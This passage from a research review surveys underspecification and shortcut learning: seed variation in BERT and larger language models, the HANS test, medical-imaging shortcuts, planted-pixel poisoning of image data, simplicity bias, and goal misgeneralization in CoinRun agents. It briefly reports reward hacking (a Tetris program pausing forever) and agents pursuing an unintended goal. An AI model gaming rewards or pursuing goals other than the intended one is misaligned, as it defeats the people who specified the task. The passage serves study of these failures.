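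D'Amour and colleagues trained 15 models, using five seeds for each of three types of recurrent unit, the component that carries information from one time step to the next. The models therefore differ in design as well as seed. Their in-distribution scores ranged from 34.6 to 36.6 on a measure of precision and recall, a slightly wider spread than in the image experiments. The researchers then shifted the time of day in each test record, and in a second version also deleted blood tests that were not directly relevant to the diagnosis. Average performance fell and the scores spread out, most of all when they made both changes.

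The researchers compared two models that differed only in the seed. One changed its risk estimates far more than the other, and the decisions that flipped in each model mostly concerned different patients and times. The researchers acknowledge that the test is imperfect, because kidney function does vary over the day and the deleted blood tests contain some medical information. In a preliminary experiment, they removed the time of day from the training data, and the resulting model scored just as well in-distribution. The data therefore allowed a model to use the time signal but did not require it to.

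The fourth case varies the choice of genetic variants rather than the random seed. A polygenic risk score adds up the small effects of many genetic variants to predict a trait, here the pressure inside the eye. Neighbouring variants tend to be inherited together, so researchers usually keep one representative of each cluster. D'Amour and colleagues used records from the UK Biobank, a large British health database, to build 1,000 scores that differ only in which representatives they use.

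All 1,000 rules predicted about equally well for people from the mainly British training population, and the choice made by a standard software tool did slightly better than the rest. For people the researchers classed as "non-British", accuracy varied far more, and the standard choice had no advantage. The rank correlation between the two sets of results was 0.135, so rank in one group accounts for less than 2% of the variation in rank in the other. The rival rules are easiest to see in this case because each one assigns the same effect to a different member of a cluster.

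### Gender stereotypes in BERT

In their language experiments, D'Amour and colleagues separated the effect of the seed in pretraining from its effect in fine-tuning. They pretrained the large version of BERT, a Google language model with 340 million parameters, five times with different seeds. They then fine-tuned each of these models 20 times for each task, producing 100 models per task.

In one task, a model rates how similar two sentences are in meaning. All 100 models matched human ratings about equally well, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.90. The stress test compares a sentence about someone in a given profession, such as a doctor walking, with the same sentence about a man and about a woman. A model that ignores gender rates both pairs as equally similar. For each model, the researchers correlated the gap between the two ratings with the percentage of women in each profession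 in US labour statistics. This correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, so some models' ratings followed real gender imbalances more closely than others' did.

In the other task, a model decides which noun a pronoun refers to. Accuracy ranged from 96.0% to 96.5%, but the correlation with the labour statistics ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. An earlier comparison of different types of pronoun-resolution system had found correlations from 0.31 to 0.55, so changing the seed made about as much difference as changing the type of system. In both tasks, a model's accuracy was only weakly correlated with its reliance on gender, with rank correlations of 0.21 and 0.08.

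Models fine-tuned from the same pretrained copy tended to resemble one another. The researchers measured this with the F statistic, which compares the variation between the five pretrainings with the variation within each. It is close to 1 if the pretraining seed makes no difference. For gender correlation, it was 9.7 in the similarity task and 7.9 in the pronoun task. Pretraining therefore determined some of the models' reliance on gender.

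A further analysis supports the claim that the models differ systematically. The researchers took 20 fine-tunings of one pretrained copy and looked for the pattern that accounted for more of the disagreement among them than any other. It explained 22% of the variation. Models at one extreme of this pattern rated "man" and "nurse" as a poor match, while models at the other extreme did not.

### One hundred fine-tunings on the HANS test

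Scores on a test of grammar also varied very widely. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned the smaller version of BERT 100 times from the same pretrained weights, changing only the starting weights of the final classifier and the order of the examples. The task was natural language inference, in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither.

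In the training data, MNLI, sentence pairs in which the first implies the second tend to share many words, so a model can do well with the shortcut of answering "implies" whenever the words overlap. HANS is a stress test that includes pairs for which this shortcut and two similar ones give the right answer and pairs for which they give the wrong one. Guessing scores 50% on it. In the pairs below, the first sentence does not imply the second, although the second uses only words from the first.

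| Construction | Example | Lowest | Highest | Average | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | The judge thanked the cook. / The cook thanked the judge. | 0% | 66% | 19% | 17 |
| Prepositional phrase | The judge by the cook thanked the nurse. / The nurse thanked the cook. | 4% | 76% | 41% | 18 |
| Relative clause | The judge thanked the cook who the nurse saw. / The judge thanked the nurse. | 9% | 67% | 33% | 14 |
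| Conjunction | The judge thanked the cook and the nurse. / The cook thanked the nurse. | 12% | 72% | 45% | 15 |
| Passive | The judge was thanked by the cook. / The judge thanked the cook. | 0% | 4% | 1% | 1 |

On held-out MNLI pairs, all 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and two models typically gave the same label to 93% of the pairs. McCoy and colleagues suggest that weak inductive biases leave training with many equally favorable stopping points, so the seed determines which one a model reaches. They recommend either stronger biases or training data that cover more kinds of sentence.

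The range from 0% to 66% comes from one part of HANS. Results were reasonably consistent in five of the test's six main categories, and only the category in the table varied this much. Across that whole category, the models' accuracy ranged from 5% to 55%, with an average of 28%. Some seeds produced models that nearly always used the shortcut, and others produced models that used it about half the time. Even the best model scored barely above the 50% expected from guessing, and none had plainly learned the grammar.

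*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) later described one group of the 100 models as using sentence structure with some success and the rest as treating a sentence roughly as an unordered bag of words. It also cites a 2022 finding that the two groups are separated in parameter space by settings with higher error. The 100 models therefore seem to have settled on a few distinct rules instead of varying at random. The MIRI researchers had this kind of case in mind, where two rival rules fit the same data.

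McCoy and colleagues guessed that models would vary even more if the pretraining also differed. D'Amour and colleagues repeated the experiment with their five pretrainings of the larger BERT and found that the pretraining seed affected HANS scores. The rank correlation between MNLI and HANS scores was 0.07. MNLI scores correlated more strongly with scores on a few other stress tests, with correlations of about 0.4 for sentences with spelling errors.

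### Seed studies of larger language models

These results come from models built in 2020 or earlier. Language models have since grown from millions of parameters to billions, and several groups have repeated the seed experiment at larger scale or with more runs.

*On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (Jordan, 2023) separates real differences between training runs from the noise of a finite test set. Jordan fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each to recognise paraphrases. For the smaller model, the standard deviation of the error rate was 0.80 points on the test set, but the estimated true value was only 0.21. For the larger model, the measured 2.24 points were nearly all real, with an estimated true value of 2.08. Seed differences on small stress tests, such as the skin-type groups, need this kind of correction before anyone draws strong conclusions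 from them.

Larger models look fairly stable across seeds on ordinary benchmarks. In *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) trained ten 7-billion-parameter language models that differed only in their starting weights, and tested them on 13 benchmarks. The standard deviation was below one point on all but two, which have only 100 and 164 questions. But the benchmarks cover general knowledge, reasoning and coding, and none is a stress test aimed at a shortcut. Models with similar scores on them can still differ on such a test, as the BERT models did on HANS.

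Results are also less stable for smaller models with less training. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) trained 1.3-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens (pieces of text) with eight seeds, and reported that accuracy on many benchmarks varied greatly even when the order of the data was fixed. HellaSwag, a test of commonsense sentence completion, was relatively stable, and it also had one of the smallest spreads in the study by Madaan and colleagues. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) offer a possible explanation in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*. They compared the probabilities that models with different seeds assign to the next word, and found that the models first become alike, then diverge, then slowly become alike again. Larger models reconverge faster, and smaller ones never do.

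*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci et al., 2025), the most systematic of these studies, compared ten training runs of Pythia, an open family of language models, at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. It describes language-model training as "largely stable". Accuracy on standard benchmarks hardly depended on the seed, except in two runs at the largest size, where the training loss spiked and performance dropped. A developer would notice such a spike, so these two runs are not evidence of underspecification.

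Accuracy was stable, but models trained with different seeds often gave different answers to individual questions. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement between seeds with Cohen's κ, which is 0 when two models agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. It settled at about 0.5. On a four-choice test with evenly spread answers, this means two models choose the same option about 62% of the time. Some of the disagreement comes from difficult questions on which the small models are close to guessing.

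Gender-bias scores also varied widely in these runs, but van der Wal and colleagues, unlike D'Amour and colleagues, attribute the variation to unreliable benchmarks with few or badly written items. They doubt that the models' biases really differ. The BERT results are some evidence that measurement error is not the only cause, because models from the same pretraining run had similar scores, which random noise would not produce. But this only shows that each pretrained copy has a lasting tendency to respond to those particular sentences in a certain way, which may not extend to other sentences about men and women.

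Two studies show that changing the seed can shift scores enough to mislead comparisons of training methods. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), the average score on downstream tasks varied by 0.5 points across three seeds, but the baseline score on a grammar benchmark varied by 1.6, and the method's apparent effect on grammar changed from slightly harmful to slightly helpful. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports that when one fine-tuning recipe was repeated with only the seed changed, scores varied about twice as much as the choice of benchmark questions would explain. Both studies concern noise in ordinary scores rather than underspecification.

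Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, looked for underspecification itself. They pretrained 278 small models, differing only in the seed, on statements about geometric relations between 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them. They then fine-tuned each model on a new task, computing an angle from four cities. In each fine-tuning example, the four cities were either all in the Americas or all elsewhere. The stress test combined cities from both groups in the same example.

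The final pretraining losses of all 278 models were within 5% of one another, but accuracy on mixed groups ranged from 7% to 50%. Only 15 models reached 30%, and 216 did no better than a failure baseline. Models that failed on mixed groups fitted unmixed groups just as well in fine-tuning, so the fine-tuning score did not predict which models would succeed. Pretraining loss did not predict success either, since only two of the 27 models with the lowest loss were among the 15 that reached 30%. Changing the fine-tuning seed mattered much less than changing the pretraining seed.

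Yang and Park also intervened on the models, which gives stronger evidence of systematic difference than comparing scores. They trained two poor models to copy a good model's internal representation of cities, and accuracy on mixed groups rose to about 28%. When they trained the poor models to copy only the good model's outputs, accuracy did not improve. The difference between seeds thus lay in how the models represented the cities internally, not in their answers on the original data.

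Yang and Park then used the public Pythia runs, which van der Wal and colleagues had found largely stable. They fine-tuned ten seeds at two sizes on facts about invented people and tested whether the models could combine two facts learned separately. Accuracy ranged from 21% to 32% at 160 million parameters and from 30% to 54% at 410 million. The two runs with training trouble may explain part of the range at the larger size, but not the range at the smaller size. Models with nearly equal scores on standard benchmarks can therefore differ on a test unlike those benchmarks. Yang and Park say it is unknown whether the effect persists in much larger pretraining runs, and none of the seed studies described here goes beyond a few billion parameters.

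### What stable results leave open

A large spread across seeds shows that the data did not determine the behaviour being tested. A small spread is much less informative, because retraining samples the near-optimal models through a single pipeline with its own biases, and it can miss some of them for two separate reasons.

Some rules appear in so few training runs that a small experiment can miss them. If a fraction *q* of runs produces a given rule, the chance that *n* runs all miss it is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. In Yang and Park's experiment, 15 of 278 runs (5.4%) generalised well. At that rate, a researcher who trained only ten models, the number in each of the retinal and skin studies, would have a 57% chance of seeing none generalise well, and might conclude that the training data led every model to the same poor rule. With 50 runs, the chance falls to 6%.

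Other rules may never appear, however many seeds a researcher tries, because the pipeline's inductive bias steers every run away from them. D'Amour and colleagues call seed variation a "conservative indicator" that underestimates the problem. The optimiser, learning rate, batch size and data representation each push training towards some solutions, and the researchers conjecture that varying these together would reveal a much larger set of near-optimal solutions.

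Stable results across seeds can be misleading. On the passive sentences in HANS, all 100 models are wrong nearly every time, and the standard deviation across seeds is one point, the smallest in the table. This agreement doesn't show whether the training data favoured the shortcut or a bias in the pipeline led every run to it. Distinguishing the two would take a training run that fits MNLI equally well and handles passives correctly.

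Researchers also need to know what to test. D'Amour and colleagues chose camera types, time stamps and gendered professions because they already suspected that these could cause problems. A model's performance on one stress test is also a poor guide to its performance on another. In the language-inference tests, models' rankings on two stress tests were usually only weakly correlated, unless both tests were designed to measure the same thing. Choosing a model for its resistance to misspellings therefore doesn't make it likely to do well on HANS.

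A learner that asked a person for help whenever its retrained copies disagreed would therefore get help with some kinds of sentence but not others. The 100 BERT models would often disagree about a sentence whose subject and object have swapped places, so the learner would ask. On passive sentences, two of the models would disagree in at most two or three cases in a hundred, and the learner would confidently give the wrong answer.

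## Shortcuts observed in trained systems and planted in experiments

Retraining a model with new seeds exposes a shortcut only if some of the retrained models avoid it. Researchers can also audit a trained system for cues it should not use, or plant a cue in the training data and check whether the model learns it.

### Levels of decision rule

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) groups many such failures under the term "shortcut learning" and sorts the rules a model might learn into four levels, each contained in the one before. It illustrates the levels with a toy experiment in which a small network learned to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In every training picture, the stars were at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right.

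1. *All possible rules.* Most of them fail. "Star if any pixel is white" is useless here, because the moons are white too.
2. *Rules that fit the training set.* Some of these only memorise the examples and fail on held-out pictures.
3. *Rules that also pass an in-distribution test.* At least three rules qualify: judging by shape, judging by location, and counting white pixels, since the moons are smaller than the stars.
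4. *The intended rule.* This one keeps working when conditions change. Here it is the shape rule.

A shortcut is a rule that does well on new data from the training distribution but fails when the distribution changes. All the rules that do well on the training distribution, including shortcuts, make up roughly what D'Amour and colleagues call the near-optimal set. In one experiment, a network trained on pictures that could be classified by either shape or location learned to use location. It did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to random guessing once location no longer gave away the answer. Nothing in the training pictures favoured shape over location, so this is a clear case of inductive ambiguity.

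Geirhos and colleagues trace shortcuts to two sources. The first is correlations in the data. Cows usually stand on grass, so a grass detector is a fairly good cow detector, and collecting far more photographs of cows doesn't remove the correlation. The second is the way classifiers learn. Training rewards a network for separating the classes and doesn't penalise it for ignoring most of a cow's defining features, so any feature that separates the classes is enough.

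Which feature a network learns depends on its inductive bias, which Geirhos and colleagues divide into architecture, training data, loss function (the measure of error that training reduces) and optimisation method. The stars and moons experiment shows the effect of architecture. Its network was fully connected, meaning that it had separate weights for each position in the picture. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network, which applies the same small detectors at every position, could not have used location. It would therefore have learned a different rule from the same pictures.

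The claim that deep networks always learn the easiest possible solution is too strong, since 100 BERT models that differed only in their random seed did not all learn the same rule. And if "easy" just means "whatever the network learned", the claim can't be wrong. Testing it requires measuring how easy a cue is before training the network, as some of the planted-cue experiments do.

### Chest drains

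A pneumothorax is a pocket of air between the lung and the chest wall, which can make the lung collapse. Doctors usually treat it by inserting a tube, called a chest drain, to let the air out. So when an X-ray shows a drain, doctors have often already found a pneumothorax in that patient.

Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, studied a network trained on a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. A radiologist reviewed its mistakes and noticed that many of the pneumothoraces it had missed had no chest drain. The team then labelled every pneumothorax in the test set as drained or not. The network's overall AUC, the probability that it ranks a diseased case above a healthy one (0.5 for guessing), was 0.87, in line with published results. It was 0.94 for pneumothoraces with a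 drain and 0.77 for those without.

Since 80% of the pneumothoraces in the test set had drains, the overall score mostly reflected performance on patients who were already being treated. The network was much worse at finding pneumothoraces in untreated patients, whose lives may depend on a diagnosis.

Patients with drains may differ from others in other ways, so the gap in AUC does not prove that the network was looking at the tubes, but later studies make this more likely. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) found that classifiers were more confident of a pneumothorax when a drain was present, in both sexes, whether or not the patient had the condition. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) reports that performance on two large image collections fell when the researchers excluded images with drains.

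Whether the data were ambiguous is a separate question. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026), a study of the same cue, uses training sets in which 75% of the cases with a pneumothorax have a drain and 75% of the cases without a pneumothorax have no drain. A drain is therefore three times as common among the sick as among the healthy, so its presence should triple the odds of a pneumothorax and its absence should divide them by three. If the lungs alone put the probability of a pneumothorax at 50%, and the drain is independent evidence, a model that uses the drain should move to 75% when there is one and 25% when there isn't. If the lungs alone put the probability at 99%, the absence of a drain should lower it only to 97%.

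Using the drain therefore improves in-distribution accuracy whenever the lungs leave real doubt, and the network's AUC of 0.77 on undrained cases suggests that they often did. This looks like a structural failure, but the doubt is partly due to the network's limited ability to read the lungs. A specialist who could identify every pneumothorax from the lungs would gain nothing from the drain, so the two rules would be tied. Whether the X-rays favour the drain or leave the choice of rule ambiguous depends partly on how well the reader can interpret the lungs.

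Testing at another hospital might not expose this shortcut, because hospitals everywhere treat pneumothorax with drains. The test would need to include untreated patients, for instance in an emergency department. CheXpert, one of the two collections in the 2026 study, has no labels for drains, so the researchers had to train a second network to find them, and they kept only its most confident predictions.

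Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also tried to find the problem automatically, which bears on the claim that a learner can notice ambiguity for itself. They grouped the test cases by the network's internal representations and compared the groups with the highest and lowest error rates. In the pneumothorax data, drains appeared in 17% of the high-error group and 84% of the low-error group, so a person inspecting the two would have a good chance of spotting the difference. On bone X-rays, the same method failed to separate the kinds of case the network handled badly. The method also needs correct labels for the test cases, and someone has to recognise what the members of a group have in common.

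### Surgical ink

Surgeons often mark a suspicious mole with violet ink before removing it. *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019) describes a test of a melanoma classifier that had been trained on more than 120,000 images and approved as a medical device in Europe. The researchers photographed 130 moles and melanomas with and without ink, then cropped the marked photographs to show only the lesion.

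| Photographs | Melanomas detected (of 23) | Benign moles wrongly flagged (of 107) | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without ink | 22 | 17 | 0.969 |
| With ink | 23 | 58 | 0.922 |
| Cropped to the lesion | 23 | 3 | 0.993 |

This is stronger evidence than the chest-drain comparison because the lesions are the same in every row. Ink alone raised false alarms from 17 to 58.

The cause is less certain. The researchers suggest that ink was more common on the melanomas in the training images, but they did not measure this. Judging by the results on cropped photographs, the data may have been closer to ambiguous than in the case of the drains. If the classifier could rank lesions almost perfectly without seeing their surroundings, using ink would have improved its score little, and a version that ignored ink might have scored just as well in training. Nobody trained that version, and 130 lesions are too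 few to be sure.

### Hospital markers

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, measured how well a shortcut could predict pneumonia in chest X-rays from two hospitals. The pneumonia rate was 34.2% at Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and 1.2% at the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center. Ranking patients only by which hospital had taken the X-ray gave an AUC of 0.861 on the combined data.

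A network trained to tell the hospitals apart correctly identified the source of more than 99.9% of the X-rays from both. Technicians place a small metal token on the patient to mark left or right, and the tokens differed between hospitals, but the network did not depend on them. On average, nearly three quarters of the regions of an NIH image were each enough on its own to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty, so masking the tokens would have done very little to hide it.

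To test whether a pneumonia detector would exploit the difference, the researchers drew five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. Every set had an overall pneumonia rate of 5%, but the split of cases between the hospitals varied. The researchers trained a network on each set and tested it on held-out patients from the same hospitals and on patients from a third source, in Indiana.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUC, same hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
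|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

As the hospital an X-ray came from becomes more informative, the in-distribution score rises and the score in Indiana tends to fall. In the most unequal set, a rule based only on the hospital would have an AUC of about 0.76, slightly better than the network achieved on the balanced set by reading X-rays. The best-scoring model under these conditions has to use the hospital, which makes this the clearest structural failure among the medical cases.

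The rise in the in-distribution scores is much better established than the fall in Indiana, where the data contained only 39 cases of pneumonia and the confidence intervals for 0.641 and 0.732 overlap. In the natural data, a network trained on all the X-rays from both hospitals scored 0.931 on them but only 0.815 in Indiana. Networks trained on one hospital alone did worse in Indiana, scoring 0.725 and 0.756. The network for which the hospital was the most useful cue therefore also did best in Indiana, perhaps because it was trained on more varied images.

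Shortcuts are also available within a single hospital. At Mount Sinai, a network could tell emergency-department scans from ward scans without error, and pneumonia was more common on the wards. The researchers discovered only afterwards that the two departments used scanners from different manufacturers.

In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee applied methods for explaining a network's predictions to models that detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. They concluded that the models relied on confounding factors instead of the disease. The Allen School (2021), their department at the University of Washington, says the study examined multiple models that others had recently proposed as diagnostic tools.

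Early in the pandemic, developers often got X-rays of infected patients from one collection and X-rays of uninfected patients from another. The source of an image therefore predicted its label perfectly in the training set, as in the tank parable. If the disease is clearly visible, a rule that detects the disease fits the training data as well as a rule that detects the source. If the disease is faint, the rule that detects the source is more accurate on that data.

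### A single planted pixel

The audits show which cue a network used, but rarely whether the network could have performed as well without that cue. Researchers can check both when they plant the cue themselves.

In *One-Pixel Shortcut*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2022) wanted to make photographs useless for training networks without permission. They used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 1,024-pixel photographs in ten classes such as "frog" and "truck". For each class, they searched for the pixel position and colour that would stand out most consistently across its photographs, then changed that pixel to that colour in every training photograph of the class. People can still recognise a frog, but the pixel's position and colour now also identify the class.

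A ResNet-18 network trained on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs labelled 94% of new photographs correctly. The same design, trained on photographs altered with a planted pixel that indicated the class, labelled 15.6% of ordinary new photographs correctly, where guessing gives 10%. Wu and colleagues then planted the pixels in photographs of other classes, so that the pixel indicated one class and the picture showed another. The network trained on altered photographs chose the class indicated by the pixel 72% of the time.

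The training data did not force this result, because a rule based on the photographs' content also fitted the data almost perfectly. The network trained on ordinary photographs was right on 99.5% of the altered training photographs. However, it was right on only 94% of photographs it had not seen, whereas a rule based on the pixel should be right on nearly all new photographs with a planted pixel. A held-out test with planted pixels would therefore have favoured the shortcut by several percentage points. A planted cue that is much easier than the real task usually has this advantage, so many experiments of this kind combine ambiguity with some structural failure.

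The network's design had little effect on which rule it learned. Wu and colleagues tried six designs, from a simple 1990s network to small transformers, and accuracy on ordinary photographs fell to between 11% and 22% for all of them. Strong augmentation did not remove the effect, and a network pretrained on ordinary CIFAR-10 and then fine-tuned on the altered version also learned the poor rule. Branwen lists augmentation and pretraining among the reasons a modern network would not repeat the tank mistake. Both failed here, but the cue had been chosen for its strength, and accidental cues will usually be weaker.

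### Texture, shape and colour

The planted pixel is much easier to learn than the intended task. Other experiments compare more ordinary features. In photographs, an object's outline and surface texture usually indicate the same label, so ordinary test images don't reveal which one a network is using. Geirhos and colleagues discuss a picture of a cat with the skin texture of an elephant. People see a cat, but standard networks classify it as an elephant.

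The 2019 paper *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* measured how often answers followed an image's shape when its shape and texture conflicted. The rate was about 22% for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and about 96% for people. When the researchers retrained the network on images whose textures they had replaced with those of random paintings, its rate rose to about 81%. Training data that separated texture from shape therefore reversed the network's strong preference for texture.

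Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, built a set of images that keeps two cues physically separate. Each MNIST-CIFAR image has a handwritten digit in one half and a small photograph in the other. Images in one class always pair a zero with a car, and images in the other pair a one with a truck. A network can solve the task with either half, and the dataset does not specify which one it should use.

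Each image in the MNIST-CIFAR dataset combines a handwritten zero or one with a photograph of a vehicle, and a network could learn to classify the images from either half. After training several standard networks, researchers randomly shuffled one half among the test images and left the other in place. Shuffling the photographs made almost no difference, but shuffling the digits reduced accuracy to about 50%, the level of random guessing. The networks had learned to tell a zero from a one and did not use the vehicles, although they could have learned to distinguish those quite accurately. MNIST-CIFAR later became a standard test for methods that train several models to disagree with one another.

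Shah and colleagues also used artificial data in which they could define a feature's simplicity exactly, as the number of straight pieces in the boundary needed to separate the classes by that feature. A feature that is low for one class and high for the other needs one piece, while a feature along which the classes alternate in five bands needs four. Networks given both kinds of feature relied on the one-piece feature, in some experiments even when it predicted the label less reliably. The shortcut then worsened the in-distribution score, so these cases are neither ties nor structural failures. An ordinary test could reveal the mistake if someone had a better model for comparison.

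The argument about easy solutions needs a measure of ease, and Hermann and Lampinen (2020) supplied one in *What Shapes Feature Representations?* They trained networks on artificial images with controlled shape, colour and texture, two of which predicted the label equally well. They then tested how accurately a linear classifier could recover each feature from the networks' internal layers. The trained networks mainly represented one of the two predictive features. This was generally the one that a linear classifier could recover more accurately before training, so researchers could usually predict it from a network with random weights.

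They also found that an easy feature sometimes suppressed a harder one that predicted the label more reliably, which agrees with Shah and colleagues. Easy features led to more consistent internal representations across training runs than hard features did. This is one reason to expect a small spread across seeds when a shortcut is very easy, because every run learns it.

Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2022) increased the number of rival cues in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* In one of their training sets, simple drawn objects vary in colour, size, shape and orientation, and each of the four determines the label. In another, the cues are the age, gender and ethnicity of faces in photographs. The researchers then tested the networks on images in which the cues no longer matched, and recorded which cue the answers followed. The answers followed colour far more than the other cues for the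 drawn objects, and ethnicity most often for the faces. A developer who trained an age classifier on photographs with this pattern could end up with an ethnicity classifier that passed every in-distribution test.

### Why the easy cue wins

Part of the explanation can be worked out by hand. Let each example have a label *y* of +1 or −1 and two cues that both determine it, *x*₁ = 3*y* and *x*₂ = *y*. The first cue is simply three times as large. A linear model computes *z* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ and answers with the sign of *z*. Under the usual loss for classification, ln(1 + e^(−*yz*)), each step of gradient descent changes the weights in proportion to

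change in *w*₁ ∝ 3 / (1 + e^(*yz*))

change in *w*₂ ∝ 1 / (1 + e^(*yz*))

If both weights start at zero, *w*₁ is always three times *w*₂. The first cue then contributes 3*w*₁ = 9*w*₂ to the model's answer and the second only *w*₂, so the model follows the first cue when the two conflict on a new example. Both cues predicted the training labels equally well, and the model favors the first because it is larger.

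Further training doesn't correct this because the factor 1/(1 + e^(*yz*)) shrinks as *yz* grows. It is 0.5 at the start, when *yz* is 0, and 0.0067 by the time *yz* reaches 5, so learning has slowed about 75-fold. By then the large cue has produced nearly all of the reduction in error, and little error remains for the small cue to reduce. Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2021) call this effect gradient starvation. Geirhos and colleagues describe it more loosely, noting that the usual loss encourages a network to stop learning once it has found a simple predictor.

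Other explanations concern where solutions lie among a network's huge number of possible parameter settings. Gradient descent tends to stop at a solution near its starting point. Wu and colleagues found that when networks first reached 90% training accuracy, those trained on the planted pixel had moved much less from their initial weights than those trained on ordinary photographs. Scimeca and colleagues estimate that far more settings use the preferred cues than the other cues, and connect this to the length of each cue's shortest description. "The object is red", for example, takes fewer words than a definition of a shape. On this account, training tends to find the simple rule because that rule occupies a larger share of the possible settings.

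More recent work has qualified the idea that neural networks have a general bias towards simplicity. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2024), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, distinguish how reliably a feature predicts the label from how available it is, meaning how easily the network can extract it from the input. They varied the two separately in artificial data and found that nonlinear networks are biased towards available features even when others are more reliable. Teney, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Redshift*, examined untrained networks with random weights. These networks are already strongly biased towards functions of a particular complexity, but the bias towards simple functions depends on particular components, such as the type of nonlinear unit, and the researchers built architectures biased towards more complex functions.

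These accounts are compatible, and in each the outcome depends on something a developer can inspect or change. None of them gives a reason to expect the easy rule to be the intended one. Simplicity bias helps when the accidental cues are more complex than the real pattern, which may be why networks generalise as well as they do, but it hurts when an accidental cue is simpler.

### The coin at the end of the level

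In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns from rewards for its actions instead of from labels. The same ambiguity applies to what the agent has learned to pursue. Under new conditions, it can keep its skills but use them to pursue something other than the intended goal, a failure researchers call goal misgeneralization.

Goal misgeneralization can occur even when the reward is correct on every training example. This makes it different from a failure caused by a badly designed reward. Geirhos and colleagues mention an example of the latter, a program that learned to pause Tetris forever to avoid losing.

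Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) demonstrated the problem in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* with CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent runs and jumps past obstacles and monsters. A program generates the levels, so the agent can train on a great many. The only reward is for collecting a coin, which in the standard game is always at the right-hand end of the level. "Get the coin" and "go to the end" therefore earn the same reward in every training level, however many there are.

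The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agents were still good at avoiding obstacles and monsters, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

They also trained agents on sets of levels with the coin in a random place in a small share of them, and the agents missed the coin much less often as that share rose from zero to a few per cent. Any level with the coin elsewhere counts against the rule "go to the end", while thousands of ordinary levels fit both goals equally well. A KWIK learner could drop the wrong rule after one level with the coin elsewhere, but the neural network needs many because it does not keep an explicit list of rival rules. The researchers could supply the right examples because they already knew what was ambiguous.

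A second experiment in the same paper repeats the finding about colour. The agents learned to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze. When they then had to choose between a red diagonal line and a yellow gem, they tended to go to the gem. The training data did not specify whether the goal was the colour or the shape, and people asked to guess might well have disagreed.

The medical cases show that networks use shortcuts in systems built for real patients, including one with regulatory approval. They are weaker evidence of ambiguity, because the cue often carried real information in-distribution and nobody trained an equally accurate model without it. In the planted experiments, the researchers know that several rules fit, and they can often predict from the cues alone which one the network will learn. This predictability helps developers, who can look for very easy cues before training and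 collect examples where those cues fail. It also makes a learner's retrained copies more likely to all share the same mistake, as the BERT models did on passive sentences.

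## Comparisons of accuracy across many different models

The seed experiments compare models of a single design. Other researchers have compared thousands of models of very different designs, and their findings seem to conflict with the seed results, because a model's in-distribution accuracy often predicts its accuracy under distribution shift almost exactly.

### Accuracy on the line

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, compared more than 3,000 models, from logistic regression and nearest-neighbour methods to convolutional networks and transformers. They plotted each model's accuracy on shifted data against its accuracy on held-out data from its training source. For many shifts, the points lay close to a straight line.

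The line is straight only after a probit transform, which replaces each accuracy with the number of standard deviations from the mean below which that share of a bell curve lies. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 97.7% becomes about 2. This stretches the scale near 100%, where each further point is harder to gain. The table gives R², the share of the variation in shifted accuracy that the line accounts for.

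| Training data | Shifted test data | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | New photographs gathered in nearly the same way | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | The test photographs with artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| ImageNet photographs | New photographs gathered in nearly the same way | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Images from 2016–2018, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
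| Wildlife photographs, pretrained models | Cameras in new places | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife photographs, models trained from scratch | Cameras in new places | 63 | 0.536 |

Models usually did worse on the shifted data, but their accuracy there could be predicted from their ordinary test accuracy, because the two followed a line. Training for longer, changing the size of the model or using anything from 1% to 80% of the CIFAR-10 training set only moved a model along that line. Under shifts like these, a developer who picks the model with the best ordinary test score also picks roughly the best one for the new conditions. If the training data had left open several rules that differed on the new photographs, models this varied should have had different accuracies there even when their ordinary test scores were similar.

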